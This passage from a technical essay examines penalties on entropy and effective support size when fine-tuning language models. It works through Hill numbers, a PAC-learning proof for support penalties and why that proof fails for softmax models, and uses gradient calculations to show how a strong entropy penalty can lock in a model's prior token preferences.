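| (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) | 3 | 2.46 | 2.13 | 1.60 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 3 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 1.11 |

$S_\alpha$ never increases with the order $\alpha$, so for every positive order it is at most the support size. It stays constant only when all possible outcomes are equally probable. The last row also shows that the choice of order can change which distribution counts as wider, since (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) is wider than (1/2, 1/2, 0) by support size but narrower by entropy.

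Ecologists know these quantities as Hill numbers, after Mark Hill, who proposed them in 1973 to measure species diversity. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) connects them to statistics, where they estimate how many equally weighted samples a weighted sample is equivalent to. In Leinster's example, there are eight species of great ape but 99.99 per cent of the individuals are human, so the Hill number of order 0 is 8 and that of order 1 is about 1.001.

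A language model's next-token distribution can resemble that of the apes. Suppose one token has nearly all the probability and each of the other 151,935 tokens in the Qwen2.5 vocabulary has probability $10^{-10}$. The support size is 151,936 and $S_{0.1}$ is about 44,000, but $S_1$ is only 1.0004. Entropy is a better guide to the risk here than support size, because the whole tail holds about 0.0015 per cent of the probability and sampling would almost never produce a token from it, even if every one of them were wrong.

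Different orders often give different rankings in real data. Leinster cites counts of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. For at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the order.

The four properties do not single out an order, so Grendár looked for a fifth. It applies when one choice depends on an earlier one, as each token depends on the tokens before it. For order 1, the effective number of combined outcomes is the effective number of first choices multiplied by the geometric mean of the effective numbers of second choices, weighted by the probabilities of the first choices. Only $\alpha = 1$ satisfies this rule.

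That makes Shannon entropy convenient for text, but the argument for it is not conclusive. Grendár calls order 1 perhaps the most reasonable candidate and leaves open whether another rule would lead to another order. Leinster shows that every order has a rule of this kind, though the average and the weights differ by order. For order 2, the average is harmonic and the weights are proportional to the squared probabilities.

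None of these measures depends on what the outcomes mean. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this as a shortcoming of Hill numbers, which treat two nearly identical species as no more alike than any other two. A language model that splits its probability evenly between "8 dozen cookies" and "eight dozen cookies" has an effective support size of two, so a penalty on any $S_\alpha$ also penalizes this harmless variation.

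### How strong the penalty has to be in the three-answer example

When no prompt repeats in the training data, the best rival in the three-answer example has a cross-entropy of 0.470, compared with 0.693 for the true policy. Adding a penalty gives the true policy a lower total loss than this rival if $\lambda$ times the penalised quantity is more than 0.223 higher for the rival.

| Penalised quantity | True policy | Rival | Smallest $\lambda$ that repairs the example |
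|---|---|---|---|
| Support size, $S_0$ | 2 | 3 | 0.223 |
| Exponential of entropy, $S_1$ | 2 | 2.460 | 0.485 |
| Order 2, $S_2$ | 2 | 2.133 | 1.674 |
| Entropy, $H = \log S_1$ | 0.693 | 0.900 | 1.077 |

Higher orders need stronger penalties because they give less weight to the rival's additional answer. From an order of about 2.7 upwards, no strength works, because the penalty would reward the rival. The rival's most probable answer has a probability of 5/8, which brings its effective support size below 2, whereas the true policy has no answer above 1/2.

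Entropy and its exponential, $S_1$, rank two distributions in the same order, but they trade off differently against cross-entropy. A small change in entropy changes $S_1$ by $S_1$ times as much. Penalising $S_1$ therefore acts like an entropy penalty that is twice as strong where the effective support size is 2, and 100 times as strong where it is 100. Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove their learning guarantee for a penalty on $S_\alpha$ whose order $\alpha$ falls towards zero as the amount of data grows, but they train language models with a penalty on entropy itself.

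### A case in which entropy picks the wrong policy

Entropy works well in the three-answer example because the true policy spreads its probability over only two answers. Suppose instead that a prompt has 100 correct answers and the demonstrator uses each equally often. A rival policy puts half its probability on one wrong answer and spreads the other half evenly over the 100 correct ones.

| | Demonstrator's policy | Rival |
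|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct answer | 1/100 | 1/200 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 5.30 |
| Support size | 100 | 101 |
| Entropy | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Exponential of entropy | 100 | 20 |
| Verifier risk | 0 | 1/2 |

Minimizing cross-entropy selects the right policy here, with or without a support penalty of any strength, whichever answers the demonstrator shows. The rival's entropy is 1.61 nats lower than the right policy's, while its cross-entropy is only 0.69 nats higher. With an entropy penalty, the rival therefore has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.69/1.61, or about 0.43. With a penalty on the exponential of entropy, a $\lambda$ of 0.009 is enough.

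An entropy penalty must exceed 1.077 to fix the three-answer example, but at that strength it selects a policy that is wrong half the time in this example. No single strength of entropy penalty works for both examples, but a support penalty of 0.3 would.

A rival policy can have a smaller support than the demonstrator only if it assigns some correct answer a probability of zero, and its cross-entropy becomes infinite as soon as the demonstrator shows that answer. But it can have a lower entropy just by making the correct answers less likely. Halving the probability of each of the 100 correct answers raises its cross-entropy by $\log 2$, or 0.69, and frees half of its probability to be put on a single output.

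A lower order can fix this example, but it has to be very low. At order 0.1 the rival's effective support size is 94, still below the demonstrator's 100, and only orders below about 0.015 put the two policies in the right order. Dhanakshirur and colleagues have a general bound on how far $S_\alpha$ can fall below the support size. If every non-zero probability is at least $\eta$ and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, then

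$$0 \;\le\; S_0(p) - S_\alpha(p) \;\le\; \frac{1 - \eta^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}}{\eta}$$

The two supports in this example differ by one answer, so the bound guarantees the right ranking when it is below one. With a smallest probability of 1/200, this requires an order below about 0.0009. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the bound approaches $1/\eta$. A distribution with no probability below $\eta$ has at most $1/\eta$ outcomes anyway, so the bound is uninformative for Shannon entropy.

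### When entropy tracks wrong answers

The 100-answer example generalises. Let the demonstrator spread its probability evenly over $K$ correct answers. Let the rival put a total of $\epsilon$ evenly on $w$ wrong answers and spread the remaining $1-\epsilon$ evenly over the correct ones. The rival's entropy differs from the demonstrator's by

$$H(\text{rival}) - H(\text{demonstrator}) = h(\epsilon) - \epsilon \log\frac{K}{w}$$

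where $h(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log\epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log(1-\epsilon)$ is the entropy of the choice between right and wrong. That choice always adds entropy. But whenever the rival goes wrong, it picks from $w$ answers instead of $K$, and if $w$ is much smaller, this removes more entropy than the choice added.

An entropy penalty counts against the rival only if the difference is positive. Rearranging the formula turns this into a condition on the probability of each single wrong answer:

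$$\frac{\epsilon}{w} \;<\; \frac{c}{K}, \qquad c = (1-\epsilon)^{-(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$$

The factor $c$ falls from about 2.7 when $\epsilon$ is small to 2 when $\epsilon$ is one half. If the rival is wrong at most half the time, its errors raise its entropy above the demonstrator's when each wrong answer is less than $c$ times as probable as a correct answer is under the demonstrator. In the 100-answer example, the wrong answer is 50 times as probable. If the rival spread the same half of its probability evenly over more than 25 wrong answers, its entropy would exceed the demonstrator's. With 1,000 wrong answers, its effective support size would be 632.

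The number of correct answers matters just as much. With two correct answers, a single wrong one must receive more than 77 per cent of the probability before the rival's entropy drops below the demonstrator's. That threshold falls to 24 per cent with ten correct answers, 2.7 per cent with 100, and 0.27 per cent with 1,000.

Real demonstrators do not use all correct answers equally often, but the formula still holds if the rival gives the correct answers in the same proportions as they do. $K$ then stands for the demonstrator's effective support size $S_1$, and $w$ for the effective support size of the wrong answers. A prompt with a million valid solutions is harmless if nearly all demonstrators write the same one, and becomes a problem only when their answers vary, for instance in how they name a variable or open a sentence.

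A lower entropy than the demonstrator's does not by itself make the rival win, because cross-entropy still charges it $-\log(1-\epsilon)$ for the correct probability it gave up. The rival has the lower total loss when

$$\lambda \;>\; \frac{-\log(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon\log(K/w) - h(\epsilon)}$$

provided the denominator is positive. For a single wrong answer with half the probability, the threshold is 0.43 with 100 correct answers and 0.25 with 1,000. Dhanakshirur and colleagues trained with strengths from 0.3 to 8, so these values are well within the range that people use. Their penalty applies to one token at a time, however, and at most positions in a worked solution there are far fewer than 100 good next tokens.

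Entropy also bounds verifier risk directly when the most probable answer is correct. Since $S_\infty$ is never more than $S_1$, that answer has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, so the risk is at most $1 - e^{-H}$. At an entropy of 0.1 nats, this is below 10 per cent, however the remaining probability is distributed. If the most probable answer is wrong, the same inequality implies a risk above 90 per cent at this entropy. The two cookie policies have an entropy of 1.00 nats and their most probable answer is correct, so their risk is at most 63 per cent. This bound is loose, as their actual risks are 10 and 47 per cent.

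Whether a model's errors satisfy these conditions depends on how they arise. In the cookie problem, a slip in the multiplication could lead to many different wrong numbers, each improbable, which raises entropy. Misreading "two dozen" as one dozen always gives 3 cookies per person, so the probability of that mistake is concentrated on one number.

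## The proof that a support penalty learns, premise by premise

Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that cross-entropy plus a penalty on $S_\alpha$ meets the PAC standard that cross-entropy alone fails. A policy's support pattern specifies which answers it can give to each prompt. The theorem requires that the policies in the set $\mathcal{H}$ have only finitely many support patterns in total. It also requires a floor $\eta > 0$ such that every policy gives every answer either probability zero or at least $\eta$. The three-answer example has two patterns and a floor of 1/8. As before, the demonstrator belongs to $\mathcal{H}$ and gives only correct answers.

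Given $m$ demonstrations, the learner selects the policy $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest average of

$$-\log h(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_m\, S_{\alpha_m}\!\big(h(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

If $\lambda_m$ grows without limit and $\alpha_m$ falls to zero as $m$ grows, this learner PAC-learns $\mathcal{H}$. That means that, with enough demonstrations, its verifier risk is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

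The proof starts from a cruder loss and then swaps in cross-entropy and $S_\alpha$ one at a time.

### A loss that only looks at supports

The crude loss is the size of the policy's support, plus $1/\eta$ whenever the demonstrated answer lies outside that support. For one prompt, let $A$ be the set of answers the demonstrator may give and $B$ the set the policy may give.

Everything in $A$ is correct, so the policy's risk is at most the probability it puts outside $A$. Each answer outside $A$ contributes at most one to that probability, so the risk is at most $|B \setminus A|$, the number of answers the policy has added. Since $A$ and $B$ share their common answers,

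$$|B \setminus A| = |A \setminus B| + |B| - |A|$$

The set $A \setminus B$ holds the answers the policy has lost. The demonstrator gives each of them with probability at least $\eta$, so their number is at most $1/\eta$ times the chance that a demonstration falls outside $B$. Putting this together,

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\Pr_{y \sim \text{demonstrator}}[\,y \notin B\,] + |B| - |A|$$

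The right side is the policy's expected loss minus the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator never misses its own answers and so its loss is just $|A|$. A policy whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's therefore has a risk of at most $\epsilon$. For a rival in the three-answer example, the inequality limits the risk to at most 1, and the actual risk is 1/4.

The factor $1/\eta$ sets the weight of missed demonstrations relative to support size. Dropping one of the demonstrator's answers reduces the support size by one but raises the weighted penalty for missed demonstrations by at least one, so it never lowers the total penalty.

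The learner sees only the average loss on $m$ examples, so the proof still has to rule out overfitting. Policies with the same support pattern have identical losses, which leaves only $|\mathcal{R}|$ loss functions to check, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of patterns, even if $\mathcal{H}$ is infinite. The floor also caps every support at $1/\eta$ answers, so the loss lies between 0 and $2/\eta$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation. It keeps all $|\mathcal{R}|$ averages within $\epsilon/2$ of their expectations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

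$$m \ge \frac{8}{\eta^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}$$

The selected policy does at least as well as the demonstrator on the sample, so its expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher.

### Bringing back cross-entropy and $S_\alpha$

With cross-entropy in place of the zero-one term, a policy that gives any demonstration zero probability has infinite loss. The demonstrator's cross-entropy is at most $\log(1/\eta)$, so the selected policy also has finite loss and therefore covers every demonstration. Its total loss is no larger than the demonstrator's, so its average support size on the training prompts exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $\log(1/\eta)/\lambda$.

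$\lambda$ has to grow because of this excess. Suppose the demonstrator uses 4,000 correct answers equally often and no prompt repeats. A rival policy that guesses the demonstrated answers can give each guess three quarters of its probability and put nearly all of the remaining quarter on a wrong answer. Its cross-entropy is 8.006 nats lower than the demonstrator's, which is enough to overcome a support penalty of strength 8. As $\lambda$ grows, the only remaining effect of cross-entropy is to rule out policies that give a demonstration zero probability. The objective then selects the remaining policy with the smallest average support.

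With $S_\alpha$ in place of support size, the proof also uses the earlier bound on the gap between them, $(1-\eta^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)})/\eta$. Every possible answer contributes at least $\eta^\alpha$ to the sum inside $S_\alpha$, so $S_\alpha$ is at least the support size times $\eta^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. The bound follows because the support size is at most $1/\eta$. The selected policy's excess support is then at most $\log(1/\eta)/\lambda$ plus the gap bound, and the gap bound vanishes as $\alpha$ falls to zero.

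No fixed order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 would work. In the earlier example with 100 correct answers, a rival puts half its probability on one wrong answer. With enough correct answers, such a rival's effective support size is about $2^{-\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ times the demonstrator's. This factor is below 1 for every such $\alpha$, so the growing penalty selects the rival however much data the learner has.

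### The number of examples

With $\lambda_m = m$ and $\alpha_m = 1/m$, Dhanakshirur and colleagues obtain a sufficient number of examples:

$$m = \max\left\{\frac{32}{\eta^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{3|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta},\;\; \frac{4}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\eta},\;\; 1 + \frac{\log\eta}{\log(1-\eta\epsilon/4)}\right\}$$

For a floor of 1/8, two support patterns, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the three terms are about 980,000, 83 and 665. The corresponding totals are 224,000 for the crude loss and 552,000 for cross-entropy with a plain support penalty. At 980,000 examples, $\lambda$ is also 980,000 and $\alpha$ is about one in a million, although a $\lambda$ above 83 and an $\alpha$ below 0.0015 are enough for the argument.

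The three-answer example has this floor and this number of patterns, but it needs far fewer than 980,000 examples. If the true policy is the demonstrator, a support penalty stronger than 0.223 selects it after one demonstration. If a rival is the demonstrator, all three answers are correct, so no policy can fail.

Much of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and a sharper argument removes both squares. A policy that covers all $m$ demonstrations will, with high probability, miss at most a fraction $\log(3|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/m$ of future ones, so on average it has lost at most $1/\eta$ times that many answers per prompt. Bernstein's inequality is tighter than Hoeffding's for quantities with a small average. Applied to the lost answers and then to the added ones, it limits the risk to about

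$$\frac{6.3\,\log(3|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\eta\, m}$$

plus the small terms due to $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. With the same numbers as before, fewer than 3,000 examples are enough.

The bound on the gap between support size and $S_\alpha$ is loose too, though for small floors even the true gap is enormous:

| Floor $\eta$ | Proved limit on the gap at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Largest gap that can occur |
|---|---|---|
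| 1/8 | 1.65 | 0.12 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 785,000 | 39,000 |

No better proof can remove the remaining factor $1/\eta$. Suppose each prompt has three correct answers, and the demonstrator nearly always gives the first, with a probability of one in a million for each of the others. The policy set contains the demonstrator's policy and one other, which splits its probability evenly between the first answer and a wrong one. After 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that all of them showed the first answer. In that case, with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1/1{,}000$, the loss selects the second policy, which has two possible answers instead of three and is wrong half the time. It takes about 350,000 demonstrations to have an even chance of seeing a rare answer. Cross-entropy without a penalty would have picked the right policy after the first demonstration.

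The weighted vote of Joshi and colleagues needs no floor. If each support pattern is treated as a candidate verifier, their bound is about 550 examples for two patterns at the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. In the example with the rare answers, the vote immediately selects the shared first answer. So the floor is needed because of the penalised loss, not because of the learning problem.

### If the demonstrator errs or lies outside the class

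The proof equates leaving $A$ with risking a wrong answer, which relies on the premise that the demonstrator is always correct. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, its errors are also in $A$, and the proof doesn't limit how much probability the policy gives them. A mistake that the demonstrator makes once in a hundred times could become the policy's usual answer without violating any of the inequalities.

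Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that imperfect demonstrators make the problem harder for every learner that returns a single answer. In their simplest case, one prompt has two answers, only one of which is correct, and the demonstrator gives the correct one with probability $1/2 + 2\epsilon$. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's success rate, the learner must determine which answer is more common, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the demonstrator is right 52 per cent of the time and the learner needs roughly 10,000 demonstrations. With perfect demonstrators, the number needed grows only as $1/\epsilon$.

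A penalty can't help here, because the policies (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) have the same support and the same entropy. A second attempt does help, because a learner that returns both answers is always right. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the $1/\epsilon$ rate holds for two or more attempts, however poor the demonstrator.

The demonstrator must belong to the policy class because the proof compares the selected policy's loss with the demonstrator's. It would be enough for some policy in the class to have the demonstrator's support pattern, even with different probabilities. Without such a policy the proof fails, as in the earlier example with ten and eleven accepted answers, where a support penalty favours the worse policy. That example has two support patterns, a probability floor of 1/11 and a demonstrator who is always correct, but the demonstrator's support is a single answer and neither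 policy shares it.

### Infinitely many patterns

Having finitely many patterns is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Suppose that prompts are numbers and the only correct answer is "low" below an unknown cut-off and "high" above it. Each possible cut-off gives a different pattern, so there are infinitely many patterns and the stated bound is infinite. Yet a learner that places the cut-off anywhere between the highest example labelled "low" and the lowest labelled "high" soon makes few errors. The proof uses finiteness only to apply Hoeffding's inequality to one pattern at a time, and standard tools for infinite classes could replace that step.

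Hanneke and colleagues assume a cap on the number of correct answers per prompt in their results on infinite classes. They prove that without this cap, no dimension computed from finite subsets of a class can separate the learnable classes from the rest. In the theorem on support penalties, the floor imposes the same kind of cap by limiting every policy to at most $1/\eta$ possible answers.

### The softmax objection

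Dhanakshirur and colleagues call the floor a natural assumption for language models because softmax never outputs zero. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, some smallest probability must exist. But if every policy in the set gives every answer a positive probability, then so does the demonstrator, which belongs to the set. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator is always correct, which is then possible only if every string of tokens is a correct answer. In that case every policy has zero risk and there is nothing to learn. If even one string is wrong, no demonstrator satisfies the premises, so the theorem does not apply.

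The floor is also extremely small. The least probable of $K$ answers has a probability of at most $1/K$. Dhanakshirur and colleagues let their model write up to 512 tokens for a GSM8K problem, and Qwen2.5's vocabulary allows more than $10^{2653}$ strings of that length. For such a floor, the stated sample bound has more than 5,300 digits.

Trying the theorem's loss on softmax policies anyway gives a strange result. If all $K$ answers have positive probability and $\alpha$ is small enough,

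$$S_\alpha(p) \approx K + \alpha K \log K + \alpha \sum_{y} \log p(y)$$

With $\lambda = m$ and $\alpha = 1/m$, the penalty equals a constant plus the sum of the log-probabilities of all the answers. Cross-entropy subtracts the log-probability of the demonstrated answer, which cancels that answer's term and leaves the constant plus the sum over the other answers. A policy can lower this loss by making one of these answers extremely improbable, regardless of where the freed probability goes.

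Suppose answer 1 is correct and demonstrated, and answers 2 and 3 are wrong. The policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the policy (0.5, 0.499999, 0.000001) is wrong half the time. With $m = 1{,}000$, the second policy's loss is 5.2 lower, so the schedule that gives the guarantee for policies with true zeros selects the much worse of the two.

### Whether a threshold rescues the theorem

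An obvious fix is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *MInTRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, defines support as the set of correct answers whose probability exceeds a threshold. *The Invisible Leash* applies a threshold to the total probability of solving a question. Both papers use these definitions to describe which successes a limited number of samples can reveal.

The probability below the threshold hardly matters for that purpose, but it does matter for verifier risk. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over two million wrong answers gives none of them a probability above one in a million. Its support at that threshold is empty, so its penalty would be zero even though it is always wrong. The proof fails at the step that bounds the probability outside $A$ by the number of added answers.

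The threshold therefore has to change the policy as well as the count, by deleting the improbable outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which deletion removes every token outside the true distribution's support. If the model gives every token at least a fraction $f$ of its true probability, the tokens in the support have a total probability of at least $f$. Any other token then has a probability of at most $1-f$, so a threshold of $1-f$ deletes every token outside the support.

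Under this condition, the threshold has to be 0.05 if the model underestimates the probability of some good token by 5 per cent, and 0.5 if it halves the probability of one. A threshold that high deletes many good tokens too, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. If one of those tokens appears in a demonstration, the truncated policy has infinite cross-entropy.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) is more hopeful. It treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a small, nearly uniform one. The mixture arises in training because an observed token with probability zero would make the loss infinite, so the model learns to give every token a little probability. If the uniform part has at most 20 per cent of the total, no unsupported token in Qwen2.5's vocabulary has a probability above about 1.3 in a million, and a tiny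 threshold removes them all.

That description does not fit plausible mistakes, though it may fit scattered junk. Policy B in the cookie table gives the 48-cookie mistake a probability of 0.40 and the valid 1.5-cookie solution 0.03, so any threshold that deletes the mistake also deletes the valid solution.

Whole answers add another difficulty, because even a good answer is individually improbable. If a demonstrator used a million valid solutions to a problem equally often, the floor could be no higher than one in a million. The stated bound for two patterns would then be about 15 quadrillion examples, and the sharper version would still be about 300 million.

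So a threshold gives the theorem some content, but only for a model that deletes improbable outputs both when it generates text and when training computes its loss. Dhanakshirur and colleagues train an ordinary softmax without truncation, and they deliberately switch truncation off in their tests with sampled decoding. Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of truncation, but every greedy policy has a support size of one, so a support penalty would be the same for all of them.

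### From the theorem to the training loss

The loss used in fine-tuning also differs from the one in the theorem:

| | Theorem | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised quantity | $S_\alpha$, with $\alpha$ falling to zero | Shannon entropy, $\log S_1$ |
| Penalised distribution | Whole answers | Next token at each position of a demonstration |
| Strength $\lambda$ | Grows without limit | 0.3 to 8 |
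| Probabilities | Zero or at least $\eta$ | Always positive |
| Demonstrations | 980,000 for the small example | 300 or 1,000 |

Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 is the most serious problem after the softmax one, because the theorem is false if entropy replaces $S_\alpha$. In the example with 100 correct answers, every premise about the policies and the demonstrator holds, with two patterns and a floor of 1/200, yet a growing entropy penalty selects the wrong policy.

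Taking the logarithm of the support size is much less harmful. Supports have at most $1/\eta$ answers, so each additional answer raises the logarithm by at least $\eta$. If $\alpha$ still falls to zero, the guarantee holds but requires more examples. A finite strength is tolerable when the floor is high. With $\lambda = 8$ and a floor of 1/8, for example, the cross-entropy term allows an average excess of only a quarter of an answer. Applying the penalty to tokens instead of whole answers changes which distribution it measures, and the theorem does not cover that change.

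Dhanakshirur and colleagues discuss the mismatch in the order because their experiments went against the direction of the theorem. On GSM8K, orders from 0.5 to 2 improved accuracy by similar amounts, while orders of 0.1 and 0.25 gave little or no reliable gain and in one setting wrecked the model. They argue that these results don't contradict the theorem, because softmax has no exact zeros. The effective floor is then the smallest probability the model represents, and the guarantee would take effect only at sample sizes far beyond reach. The theorem doesn't predict which fixed order will work best on a finite data set. They conclude that Shannon entropy is the convenient choice and an effective one.

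The experiments do not contradict the theorem, but the explanation by sample size understates the problem. It treats the missing zeros as a very small $\eta$, which enough data could in principle overcome. Without exact zeros, a demonstrator from the model class cannot always be correct unless every answer is correct, and no amount of data changes that. The theorem shows that controlling support can work for policies that have exact zeros. The case for an entropy penalty on a softmax model has to rest on how the penalty changes the model's probabilities and on the training runs.

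## What the entropy penalty does to the probability of each token

The guarantee for support penalties does not apply to softmax models, but the gradient of the loss shows how an entropy penalty changes their token probabilities. The demonstrated token still gains probability when the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty can make it less likely and raise the probability of tokens the model already rated as likely, whether or not they are correct.

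### The gradient at one position

For an answer of $T$ tokens, Dhanakshirur and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Take a single position with demonstrated token $y$, and let $p_k$ and $u_k$ be the probability and logit of token $k$. Under the softmax, raising $u_k$ changes the probability of token $j$ at the rate $p_j(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - p_k)$, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The entropy therefore changes at the rate

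$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial u_k} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\, p_j\,(\mathbf{1}[j=k] - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

Adding the familiar cross-entropy part, probability minus target, gives the whole gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y] - \lambda\, p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the penalty raises the logit of every token for which $\log p_k + H$ is positive. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, locate the change of sign at $p_k = e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective support size $S_1$. If the effective support size is four, the penalty raises the logits of tokens with a probability above a quarter and lowers the logits of those below it. The penalty does not depend on which token the demonstration contains.

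### A case worked by hand

Suppose a solution to the cookie problem begins with "Beth", but the model gives "Beth" a probability of 0.1. It gives "Each", as in "Each batch has 24 cookies", a probability of 0.8 and "The" the remaining 0.1. The entropy is 0.639 nats, so $e^{-H}$ is 0.53. Only "Each" has a higher probability than this, so the penalty raises only its logit. The table shows the push on each logit, which is the negative of the gradient.

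| | "Each" (model's choice) | "Beth" (demonstrated) | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Push from cross-entropy | −0.80 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Push from the penalty at $\lambda = 1$ | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Total at $\lambda = 1$ | −0.47 | +0.73 | −0.27 |
| Total at $\lambda = 8$ | +1.86 | −0.43 | −1.43 |

At $\lambda = 1$, training still raises the probability of the demonstrated token, but a little more slowly than it would without the penalty. At $\lambda = 8$, the training step lowers that probability and raises the probability of the token that was already most likely.

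"Each" starts to gain probability at a penalty strength of about 2.4, and at first only "The" loses any. "Beth" starts to lose probability at about 3.7. Its logit keeps rising until 5.4, but the logit of "Each" rises faster, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

The penalty affects a demonstrated token with the same probability of 0.1 quite differently if the model is unsure. Suppose 900 other words share the remaining 0.9 equally. Then $e^{-H}$ is 0.0016, and the demonstrated token's probability is far above it. At $\lambda = 8$ the penalty adds 3.3 to the cross-entropy push of 0.9, so the model learns the token much faster.

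*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first situation, where the demonstrated token's probability and the model's entropy are both low, a "confident conflict". The paper attributes much of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's other abilities to such tokens. Most of the damage disappeared when the loss excluded tokens in the bottom 15 per cent for both probability and entropy. This is some support for a loss that resists these updates, but a strong entropy penalty reverses them, making the demonstrated token even less likely.

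### The strength at which a demonstration can lose

The remaining words lose ground at both strengths in the table, which leaves a contest between the demonstrated token and the model's favourite. With only two tokens, the demonstrated one at probability $p$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p} + \lambda \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The demonstrated token loses probability when this is positive, which means

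$$\lambda\, p \log\frac{1-p}{p} > 1$$

The factor after $\lambda$ has a maximum of 0.278, at $p = 0.218$. The demonstrated token therefore gains probability from any starting point if $\lambda$ is below $1/0.278$, or about 3.59. For larger $\lambda$, it loses probability over a range of starting points.

| $\lambda$ | Range in which the demonstrated token loses probability |
|---|---|
| 3.59 or less | none |
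| 4 | 0.134 to 0.307 |
| 6 | 0.061 to 0.396 |
| 8 | 0.039 to 0.427 |

At $\lambda = 8$, a demonstrated token whose probability starts between 0.039 and 0.43 falls towards 0.039 and stays there. One that starts lower rises to the same value. The probability doesn't fall to zero, because the penalty's push shrinks along with it while the push from cross-entropy approaches its maximum. Only a token that starts above 0.43 ends up as the most probable one. If it starts below 0.43, the model would continue to write the token it originally preferred under greedy decoding.

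The lowest possible loss is still at $p = 1$, where both terms are zero. But because the penalty isn't convex, the loss has a second minimum at $p = 0.039$, where it is 4.56, and training gets stuck there.

These thresholds are calculated from the formula rather than measured in a trained model, and they assume that the logits at one position can move freely. In a network, all positions share the same parameters. If other demonstrations also begin with "Beth", they may raise the word's probability above 0.43 in this problem too, and other updates may lower it. Training also lasts only about 188 updates (three passes over 1,000 problems in batches of 16), so many tokens will never reach the probability at which they would settle. The thresholds mainly indicate the direction in which a strong penalty moves a token's probability.

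Whether that direction is good depends on which answer the model already favored. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a choice between a correct and an incorrect answer. Lowering entropy strengthens whatever helps the correct answer if that answer is already the more probable one, and weakens it if that answer is less probable. In the example above, "Each" opens a valid solution, so keeping it does no harm. If the contested token were the 12 in "4 × 12 = 48", the penalty would preserve the mistake that yields 3 cookies per person.

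A control experiment by Dhanakshirur and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained on final numbers without any working, a format in which the ordinary fine-tuned model was right only 11 per cent of the time. Penalty strengths of 6 and 8 lowered accuracy, but strengths up to 4 did not. When a model is usually wrong, the penalty mostly preserves wrong guesses, which could explain the drop, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

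### When demonstrations disagree

Even if each problem comes with a single solution, the same choice recurs across problems. Some writers begin with the person's name and others with the quantity. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the demonstrations choose one token, the rest choose another, and the model cannot tell from the prompt which to expect. Cross-entropy alone would settle at $p = q$. With the penalty, $p$ settles where

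$$p - q = \lambda\, p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the target split is even, $p = 0.5$ always satisfies this equation. Near that point, cross-entropy pushes $p$ toward 0.5 and the penalty pushes it away, with equal strength at $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the even split is unstable, so any slight initial preference grows until one token dominates.

| $\lambda$ | Favoured token, even split | Favoured token, 70/30 split |
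|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

If both tokens lead to correct answers, the penalty reduces variety but not correctness. If the 30 per cent are mistakes in the demonstrations, a penalty strength of 0.5 cuts the error rate from the demonstrator's 30 per cent to 19 per cent.

The last entry in the table assumes that the model ends up favouring the majority token. When the penalty strength $\lambda$ is above about 2.2, the model can instead end up favouring the minority token, because its starting preference can outweigh the evidence in the data. At $\lambda = 8$, a model that initially gives the majority token a probability of less than 0.47 ends up giving it about 0.02, even though 70 per cent of the demonstrations show that token.

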